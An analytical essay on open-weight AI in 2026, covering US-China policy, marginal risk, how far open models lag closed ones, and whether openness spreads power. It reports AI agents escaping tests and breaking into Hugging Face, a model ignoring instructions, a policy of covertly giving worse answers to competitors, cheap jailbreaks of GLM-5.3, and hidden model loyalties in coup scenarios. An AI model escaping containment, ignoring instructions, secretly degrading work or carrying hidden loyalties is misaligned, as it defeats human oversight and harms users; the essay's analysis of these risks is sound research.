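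A year later, officials in Washington were debating whether Americans should be allowed to use the open models that China had promoted. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, in a post that Lawfare quotes. ChinaTechNews reported in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) that officials were considering measures short of a ban, including limits on what the government itself could buy.

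By mid-October, nearly three months after the companies' letter defending open weights, the government had neither banned Chinese open models nor added their developers to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). (Zhipu was already on the list.) Part of the difficulty, according to Sharma, is that a ban on downloading a freely available file may be unlawful, so every restriction Congress had passed by September concerned the government's own purchases. For instance, a defence law of December 2025 told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Meanwhile, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

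The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party stated this position most clearly in a joint investigation published in November. The committees had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor how they used Chinese models. They found that American companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model could compete on price and performance. The committees compared the danger to the one posed by Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers had bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

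The committees also warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

Suppose an American company publishes a model with the same hacking ability. A criminal could download it and remove its safeguards just as easily, so someone who mainly feared misuse would object to both models, while someone worried about dependence on China would welcome the American one. The committees' main recommendation fits the concern about dependence much better, and an official could support it whether they thought a catastrophe was likely, unlikely or not worth considering.

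A model's nationality can still matter for safety. The committees say that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and a government can require safety tests from companies subject to its laws. A hidden fault in a Chinese model would be a good reason to prefer an American one. But preferring the American model would not stop people from misusing either model once its weights were public.

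The American government has also been willing to restrict American models. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to organisations it trusted and then prepared a less capable version for the public. Officials still tried to control access to that version, in what Webster calls "a somewhat confused US effort". The government intervened over this closed model because of its capabilities, but it was considering action against open Chinese models largely because they were Chinese.

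### Europe and smaller states: avoiding dependence

In 2026, Anthropic cut off international access to Fable 5, then its newest model, and Z.ai released a large open model a day later, according to The Strategist. The cutoff gave other countries a practical reason to want weights they could run themselves. A hospital in Lyon that had built its software around Fable, for example, would have had to find a replacement, while one running downloaded weights could have carried on.

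The EU's AI Act regulates the risks of the most capable models but exempts open-source developers from some of its duties. Europe's best-known developer of open models is the French company Mistral. In December 2025 its Mistral Large 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were the only non-Chinese entries among the 25 highest-rated open models listed by Meinhardt and colleagues. Investors also see value in a European supplier. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025. But Mistral has kept some models, such as Mistral Medium 3, for paying customers. A European government could therefore support Mistral for the sake of independence without caring much whether a given model is open.

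Switzerland has gone further towards openness with a less powerful model. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. It is open-source AI in the strict sense, so a Swiss court or hospital can find out what went into it. The larger version has 70 billion weights, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Because it is so much smaller, support for it is weak evidence of whether the Swiss authorities would publish a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

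The UAE has paid for open models since 2023, when a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon. In September 2025, the country's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The university then trained a 70-billion-parameter model of its own, K2-V2. Publishing good models brings a small country attention from researchers and customers that it could hardly get by selling access to a closed model. The UAE is still not fully independent, though, because it relies on American chips.

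Other countries adapt foreign models instead of training their own. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Sharma notes that developers in South-East Asia build on both American and Chinese models so that neither country can dictate terms. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

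Sharma doubts that access to a model's weights alone makes a country sovereign. A downloaded model still runs on chips that somebody else makes, and within a year there will be a better model that the supplier may not share. She compares this with Ethiopia, which accepted $1.5 billion in Chinese credit in 2006 to build a telephone network with ZTE equipment. It got the network without having to liberalise its economy, but later had to bring in Huawei as a second supplier to recover some bargaining power.

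The comparison probably exaggerates how dependent countries are now. Replacing thousands of radio masts takes years, whereas a ministry may be able to move its data and software to another model in a few months. Sharma accepts this but expects switching to become harder as engineers train on one family of models and build tools for it. She proposes that the United States offer good open models and affordable computing power, and her argument for this does not depend on how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is.

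### Would a leading state keep publishing?

Many of China's reasons for openness would weaken if it took the lead in AI. Its officials could no longer wait for the Americans to run into trouble first. The United States, which now has better models, would gain from downloading Chinese ones. Chinese companies would also have more to lose from giving away a product that customers could not get elsewhere. Some have already held models back.

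| Company | What it has kept closed | What it has published |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 Max, the strongest Qwen 3.6, and Qwen 3.7 | Most of the Qwen family, including Qwen 3.8 Max |
| ByteDance | Doubao, and its best image and video models | Some other models |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.0 | Some ERNIE 4.5 models, from June 2025 |
| Zhipu | Its best model in 2024 | Its main models since DeepSeek's R1 |
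| Moonshot | No recent flagship | Kimi K3, though large hosting companies must negotiate terms |

Business explains this pattern more than fear of AI does. Alibaba runs a huge cloud service, so it has the chips to serve customers itself and wants to sell them other things. Webster thinks this is the most likely reason it withheld the best version of Qwen 3.6. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have much less computing power, and they publish their main models. This difference supports the idea that a shortage of chips encourages openness, and suggests that American export controls may have increased the number of open-weight Chinese models. If so, Chinese companies might publish less if they had plenty of chips, even if China's view of the risks stayed the same.

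Alibaba changed its mind about Qwen 3.8 and announced on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech, that the new model would be open. The Strategist suspects that the speech was the reason, but Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before the speech, so Alibaba may have been responding to a competitor instead. Like Moonshot, Alibaba asks outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. Such a licence lets a developer publish its weights and still earn money from large customers, at least where it can enforce the terms.

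Political pressure for openness could also continue after China took the lead in AI, since developing countries would still want free models and the Chinese government would still want their goodwill. But the government could keep that goodwill with models slightly less capable than the best. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, wrote in 2025 that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs", one to build an ecosystem and the other to protect national security (quoted in The Strategist). Meta and OpenAI already publish some models while keeping their best closed. The Chinese government could follow the same policy by automatically licensing older models and refusing to license the newest.

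## How much danger do open weights add?

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A government that lets developers publish older models but not the newest is assuming that the older ones have a low marginal risk. Even a very dangerous model can have a low marginal risk if people can easily get something similar. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, for example, is for publishing a model rather than keeping it behind good safeguards, and it would be lower if an equally capable model were already public.

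### Marginal risk

The invented figures below show how much the effect of publishing a model depends on what criminals already have. The model in this example can find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software. If all criminals could use such a model freely, they would do an assumed $10 billion of damage a year.

| What criminals can already use | Damage before release | Damage after release | Marginal risk |
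|---|---|---|---|
| A comparable open-weight model | $9.5 billion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Only closed models with strong safeguards | $1 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Only closed models with weak safeguards | $6 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |

Releasing an open model gives criminals little except a wider choice if a comparable open model already exists. If closed models have weak safeguards, many criminals are already getting help from them, and the release mainly saves them from having to get around refusals and open new accounts. A company that improves the safeguards on its closed models therefore raises the marginal risk of other companies' open releases, even though the open models have not changed.

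Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge a single release, because the developer isn't held responsible for harm that would have happened anyway. It works badly as a rule for a long series. Suppose developers may publish any model that adds no more than 5 per cent to the existing damage. Each release then becomes part of the starting point for the next. After twenty releases the damage could reach about 2.65 times its original level (1.05^20), even if every developer has obeyed the rule. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit the total increase since a fixed date.

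Developers can also excuse a release by pointing to a rival. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, only well-guarded closed models are available to the public, and each company expects the other to publish its weights in a month. Each can say that its own release brings the damage forward by only a month, which is $750 million on the figures above. Both then publish, and neither takes responsibility for the remaining $8.25 billion of the first year's damage. The excuse is valid only if the rival would have published regardless.

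### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a company can give trusted defenders the head start that Mowshowitz recommends.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of this lag for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from February. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, one of those closed models.

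AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack defenders who would notice an intruder.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many security tests into one index. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on the index, had reached the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some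 of the scores come from only a few tests.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka found a much shorter lag using an index of general ability. By his measure, the best open model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Part of the disagreement comes from the date to which the lag is measured. AISI compares the release dates of two models. Lee and Barry counted back from October, although Z.ai had planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Counting from then would give a lag of between four and six months, which is close to AISI's result. Raschka measures Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag both ways, as 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November and 93 days a month later. A lag measured to the present grows by a day every day until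 another open model comes out. If a new one came out every four months and was two months behind on release, the lag would range from two to six months.

The lag also depends on which ability is tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at four months for general ability, six to seven for hacking, and about seven for a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

Estimates of the lag also depend on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more closely to well-known tests. If so, public benchmarks overstate how capable these models are.

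Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. At a given time, the best closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, got nearly the same answer from Epoch's general index.

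| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, between release dates | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, counted back from October | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, counted back from 3 December | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
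| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

A reasonable estimate is that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. The true gap may be larger, because closed companies can have stronger models they have not announced. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed since 2025, but the estimates Epoch AI lists for the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

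A less capable open model may still attract criminals because it is cheap. A full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker who needs only one success can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent after ten attempts and 85 per cent after eighteen. Repeated attempts do not help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, and in a real network failed attempts might alert somebody.

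### Three tests of open-weight safety

When OpenAI was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how they trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, then compared them with other open and closed models. These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both areas. They were possibly a little better at biology than existing open models, but not by enough to advance the frontier much. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to publish.

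This was a demanding test, since few criminals have OpenAI's staff or computing power. It also measured marginal risk against the open models of August 2025, so a comparison with today's open models would come out differently.

In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to make open models safer by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion weights, knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

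But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful when the information is also hard to find elsewhere. The models were also very small. One with a thousand times as many weights might work out some of what the filter had removed, and an attacker with more money could retrain it for longer. These results are consistent with Greenblatt's guess that removing virology would cut the risk to a half or a third, but the study did not measure how many attacks filtering would prevent.

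Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 shows what can happen when a developer publishes a capable model with weak safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

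Once a model has been downloaded, its own refusals are the only safeguard left. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers also found that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos, could build a complete attack on a piece of software by itself. They concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do.

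Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. But other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's abilities. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

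Stronger refusals would have stopped some casual criminals but not those able to retrain the model. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude therefore reflects both Z.ai's choices and the limits of any safeguard released with the weights. Of the cases in the worked example, GLM-5.3 came closest to the one with the highest marginal risk, because the comparable closed models were well guarded.

### Hacking: do attackers or defenders gain more?

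The offence-defence balance of an ability is whether attackers or defenders gain more when many people have it. Attackers and defenders use the same skills in hacking, and defenders have benefited a great deal from AI so far. The organisations that Anthropic trusted with Claude Mythos used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models became public. Z.ai argues that small organisations need open tools for the same purpose, and it launched a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. A hospital or a volunteer software project may not be on any company's list of trusted defenders, but it can use an open model without applying for access.

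The harm has also been slower to appear than some people feared. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Within five months, GLM-5.3 gave everyone something close to Mythos. Yet in early October, Stewart (2026) cited data in *The Epoch Brief* showing that cyber incidents had held flat since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Lambert had treated the fear of crippling attacks as a testable prediction, and he expected it to turn out wrong.

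Those data came out before "Black October" and only about six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due, which left little time for criminals to adopt the new tool or for victims to discover break-ins. The surge in disclosed flaws that followed is hard to interpret, because disclosures would also surge if defenders were successfully finding and fixing old flaws.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. Firefox's developers, for example, publish changes to its code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch (2026) gave GLM-5.3 those fixes. The model worked out what each one repaired and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. One of these attacks could have stolen files from a person's computer when they visited a malicious website. Lambert points out that a criminal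 would still have to set up such a site and bring people to it, so finding the flaw is only one stage of an attack.

Suppose an attacker used to need 30 days to turn a published fix into an attack, and users received the update after 20 days, so nobody was exposed. If AI cuts the attacker's time to two days and the update still takes 20, users are exposed for 18 days. Firefox's developers could solve much of this by publishing fixes and updates closer together. But the owner of an old hospital scanner may have to wait months for the manufacturer to test an update, and some devices never get one.

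So defenders may gain more from AI where software updates itself, and attackers where it does not. A head start helps both groups of users only if someone uses it to deliver fixes as well as to find flaws. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning in June, before GLM-5.3 existed, and seem to have stopped relying on restrictions. According to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, they believe that no one can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people any longer, and that organisations have to be ready.

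### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known AI hacking incident of 2026 involved closed models. In July, agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as an AI carrying out every stage of a real attack by itself. Booz Allen sells cyber defence to governments and so gains from alarm about attacks, but OpenAI itself disclosed the incident.

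Nobody had published or stolen those models' weights, and no criminal had bypassed their safeguards. Keeping weights secret offers no protection when the developer's own tests go wrong, and a frontier company runs its most powerful models before anyone else does. Such a failure is close to the accident antirez expects. Closed models have also helped human attackers. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which its own model, Claude, did nearly all the work.

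OpenAI could shut down its agents and change how it tested them, but nobody can do that for every copy of a published model. Open models have shown some of the same behaviour. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports several cases in which agents escaped from tests, including one involving Kimi K3 that outside researchers found. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

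The incident therefore weakens the claim that closed models are safe, so the baseline for marginal risk should include accidents at closed companies. The incident is much weaker evidence that publishing weights is safe.

### Biology: a longer road for both sides

Evidence about biological attacks is more limited, because they are rare and researchers cannot safely test whether a model would help someone complete one. AISI warns that its results on hacking are not evidence about other abilities.

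Recent open models seem to comply with dangerous requests. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in hacking and in dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, and its ability was only a few months behind that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This suggests that its safeguards are weak. It does not show that an amateur could make a weapon with the model's help, because a model that can answer a difficult question about viruses may still be unable to correct a beginner's mistakes in a laboratory.

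An attacker also has to do physical work, and each stage can fail. Suppose an amateur must get through five stages and has a 20 per cent chance at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If a model raises the chance at two stages to 60 per cent, the overall chance rises ninefold, to about 1 in 350. If DNA manufacturers then screen orders well enough to cut the chance at another stage to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls back to about 1 in 3,500. Those who emphasise the ninefold increase and those who emphasise how often amateurs fail can therefore both be right about the same model. Even a 1 in 350 chance is alarming if there are enough attempts or the pandemic could be large enough.

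Defenders can interrupt a biological attack at several points before it happens, but they have fewer options afterwards, partly because, as Amodei argues, a vaccine takes far longer to make than a weapon. Protective equipment also has to be manufactured and stored in advance, whereas a company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight. A half-year lag between closed and open models therefore helps defenders much less in biology than in hacking. They can repair thousands of programs in six months, but a government that began preparing for a pandemic only when a closed model became dangerous would probably not be ready when an open one caught up.

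Developers can do more before release to limit a model's usefulness for biological attacks than for hacking. Most customers don't need a model to cover virology, so a company can leave it out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. It could hardly do the same for hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to break software is also needed to write it.

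## Do open weights spread power over AI?

Some people would accept the added danger of open weights because they are more afraid that one company or government will control AI. Publishing a model's weights gives away power, but mostly over how people use that model. Whoever has the computing power, data and staff to train the next model still decides what it can do and who gets it first.

### A way out for users

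A company that rents out a closed model can raise the price, forbid a use, change the model or close a customer's account. It has less freedom to do these things when customers can download a model that is nearly as good, because they will leave if it overcharges them or forbids too much.

In the summer of 2026, researchers criticised Anthropic for a policy under which its AI could quietly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy, but Konwinski thought the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". A developer cannot impose such a policy on a model running on somebody else's machine. Scientists also benefit because published weights stay the same. According to *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*, other researchers can in principle retrieve the weights later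 and rerun a study, although an exact repeat may need the same software, hardware and settings. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* notes that some leading AI companies block users from whole countries, which they could not do with a published model.

Customers can leave a closed model without owning chips, because several companies may host the same open model and compete to run it. But this shifts some of their dependence to the hosts. Chatham House, a British policy institute, pointed out in a 2024 essay that people who buy AI services indirectly pay an even smaller set of cloud companies for the computing power. A customer who switches from a closed model to an open one hosted by one of those companies must follow the host's rules instead of the developer's.

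A customer can also switch from one closed model to another, so open weights matter most when all the closed-model companies forbid the same thing. Hugging Face found this when commercial models refused to help it analyse the July break-in.

Publication also lets outsiders inspect a model, which should make it harder for a developer to mislead them about it. But they can see less than they used to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, found that the share of downloads that were of models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Inspecting an open model also reveals little about a rival's closed one, which may be the model people most need to check.

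### Do open models hold prices down?

Suppose an accounting firm could get $100 worth of work a month from a closed model, or $80 worth from an open model that costs $10 a month to run. The open model would leave the firm $70 better off, so the firm would pay at most $30 for the closed one. If the open model could do only $40 worth of the work, that limit would rise to $70. If it could do none of the work, the closed company could charge up to $100. Open weights should therefore hold down prices for routine work but have little effect on the price of work that only the best models can do.

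Recent prices mostly fit this. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 20 models on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, scored 0.340 and cost $0.42 per million output tokens, about a fifth of the price of the closed GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.311 and cost $2.00. However, GPT-5 Mini is a small model and far from the frontier.

An open model with a low price per token can still cost more to run than a closed one if it writes much more. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned on wrote about ten times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and cost $0.83 per run, compared with $0.61 for Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 cost far more, at $4.41, and Qwen cost $0.18 with reasoning turned off.

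It is less clear that closed companies cut their prices in response. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch models by changing a single piece of text. When DeepSeek released its models in early 2025 at about a tenth of the usual price, the list prices of existing models barely moved. The price of a given level of ability has fallen by 71 per cent a year, but almost entirely because developers released new models that were better or cheaper. These included both open and closed models, so open weights explain only part of the fall.

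Buyers on OpenRouter also care much more about quality than price. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model one standard deviation more able than another (a measure based on how widely models differ) gets about fifteen times the share of use at the same price, whereas a 1 per cent price cut raises a model's share by only about 0.7 per cent. On these estimates, the weaker model would have to cost about a fiftieth as much to attract the same use (e^(2.74/0.69) is about 53). The true discount is probably smaller, because expensive models may have advantages that aren't in the data. But even at the top of the researchers' range for the effect of price, the weaker model would have to cost about a thirteenth as much.

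*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that people used closed models for high-value tasks and open models for cheap tasks that they run in large numbers. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models had 80 per cent of use and 95 per cent of revenue. On those figures, closed models earned nearly five times as much per unit of use as open models, so most of their customers probably did not think an open model was just as good.

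OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have built a model into their systems to move more slowly. For those companies, an open alternative is a weaker limit on what a supplier can charge.

### Who makes the open models?

If publishing weights spread the power to build AI, the number of organisations behind popular models should have grown, and for a while it did. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Longpre and colleagues. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty later rose from about 20 per cent to more than half. The share for all companies fell from 69 to 37 per cent, while the share for people with no stated affiliation rose from 17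 to 39 per cent.

Much of this followed the release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Thousands of volunteers adapted it to particular artistic styles, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Others convert models into forms that are easier to run, and three such groups accounted for more than 22 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025. These groups have real influence over which models the public can use, but they depend on others to train models worth converting.

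Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14 per cent. The figures are also weak evidence about the frontier, because the median model downloaded that year had 406 million weights, about one seven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. A community of people who adapt small models can flourish even if a handful of companies control the large ones.

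### Using a model and building the next one

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against expecting too much of openness in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They agreed that open models could offer transparency and let people reuse and extend them. But after examining the other things AI requires, including data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, they concluded that openness alone did not change the concentration of power. It could even strengthen large companies. When outsiders build on a company's free tools, their work fits easily into its products, and the company can adopt it without paying for it.

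Chatham House took a more hopeful view of some of the same history. It cited PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software that Meta and Google made for building AI models, as evidence that AI had developed openly. Widder and colleagues pointed out that these tools also let the two companies shape how everyone else builds AI. Both readings are fair, because a student with no money can use PyTorch, and Meta still benefits when that student learns to work the way its engineers do.

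Widder and colleagues wrote before DeepSeek became famous. Since then, Chinese companies with far fewer chips than their American rivals have built models close to the frontier, so more companies can build leading models than it seemed in 2024. But the newcomers are well funded and have expert staff. Konwinski estimates the full cost of training a new frontier model at billions of dollars. A university department with a $10 million grant could pay for half a per cent of a $2 billion project, and having the previous model's weights would not make up the difference.

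Alexander makes a similar distinction in Astral Codex Ten. He compares people who own their models to "free yeomen", the English farmers who owned their land, and people who rent them to "corporate serfs". But he also says that people who have today's weights can use a model "but not improve upon it". That is slightly too strong, since they can fine-tune it, often to great effect, but they can't produce its successor. If developers stopped publishing weights, people could keep using the models they had, but those models would fall further behind the newest ones each year.

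So open weights give many people power over how AI is used, but they spread power over its development only a little. If someone's main worry is that a few companies will decide how AI develops, this seriously weakens the case for open weights.

### Bostrom's trade-off

Bostrom had described the difficulty in the paper he wrote in 2016 and published in 2017. He separated the control problem, how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. He expected openness to make the AI race closer, which would make the control problem harder to solve but also make it less likely that a small group captured the benefits.

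A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI less capable. Bostrom gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the slower speed for a while and look for a better method, but a developer in a close race would lose to somebody who skipped the safety measure.

He also argued that if everybody has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, so influence over AI would tend to follow existing wealth and political power. This might appeal to people who would rather have elected governments and established institutions in charge than whichever laboratory makes a breakthrough, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that openness would make power more equal.

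Spreading power can be dangerous in itself. Bostrom worried about technologies that favour attackers, such as a cheap microorganism that can devastate the environment and is very expensive to defend against. If each group able to make one had a 1 per cent chance of releasing it in a given year, the chance of a release that year would be about 5 per cent with five independent groups and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Fewer groups could also agree on limits more easily. Bostrom concluded that, for someone trying to minimise existential risk, a closer race between AI developers looked harmful on balance, though outside help with safety counted in favour of openness.

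Developers might keep the benefits by publishing early and stopping before AI becomes dangerous. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can return to secrecy whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't commit it to sharing the AI that matters most. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI, which publish older models while keeping their best ones closed, give people useful tools now without committing to share power later.

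### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme form of concentration of power. Anyone who wants to take over a country by force needs help from many people, and soldiers or officials can refuse. The paper argues that AI able to do those people's jobs could remove this check. A president might replace part of the army and civil service with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company might secretly train its models to serve his or her interests, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including ones used by the armed forces. Or a small group might keep for itself AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

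Open weights would do little against a president who commands an army of obedient machines, even if they let citizens run a good language model at home. Laws and technical rules that make military AI refuse illegal orders would address this danger more directly, as would sharing control of the AI among several people.

Open weights could help somewhat more against secret loyalties, since independent researchers could search a published model for them. But a loyalty might appear only in response to a particular signal, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its weights. The plotters could also publish a clean version and give the army a different one. If they published a model with a hidden loyalty, that loyalty might spread into thousands of products before anyone noticed.

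Open weights seem most relevant to the third danger, because publication is supposed to prevent exclusive access. But the plotters would be using a model they had not released. Open models lag the best announced closed ones by several months, and the lag behind secret models may be longer. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the present rate. The plotters would probably also own far more chips than their opponents, so even a leak of their best weights might not make the two sides equal.

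Still, a weaker model could help people resist a coup. Plotters who controlled the main AI companies could cut off journalists, judges and opposition politicians from closed models on the first day, but not from open models they had already downloaded. A court could keep using an old model to search documents, and a newspaper could use one to check its computers for intruders. Defenders don't always need the best AI if they also have the law, public support and much of the army on their side. But in the coup that Davidson and colleagues fear most, the army's loyalty no longer matters.

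Publishing the frontier model itself would do more to prevent exclusive access, but it would also make the model available to terrorists and would-be dictators. Davidson and colleagues propose instead that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no one group has them alone. They also want audits for hidden loyalties, better security, and explicit rules against using AI to help a coup.

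### Other ways to spread power

Konwinski's research commons would bring together people from many institutions and give them top-level computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers could work near the frontier without joining a closed laboratory. He compares the choice with the early internet, when people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept the basic protocols open to everyone.

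The comparison shows what could be gained, but a protocol is a set of rules that costs almost nothing to copy, whereas someone has to pay for each new frontier model. Konwinski admits the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes a smaller budget would push its researchers towards methods that richer laboratories overlook. Even if that didn't happen, the commons could give governments expert advice from people who don't work for an AI company, but it would be a much weaker check on a company determined to keep a large lead. Konwinski doesn't say what the commons should do with a model that could help someone make a weapon.

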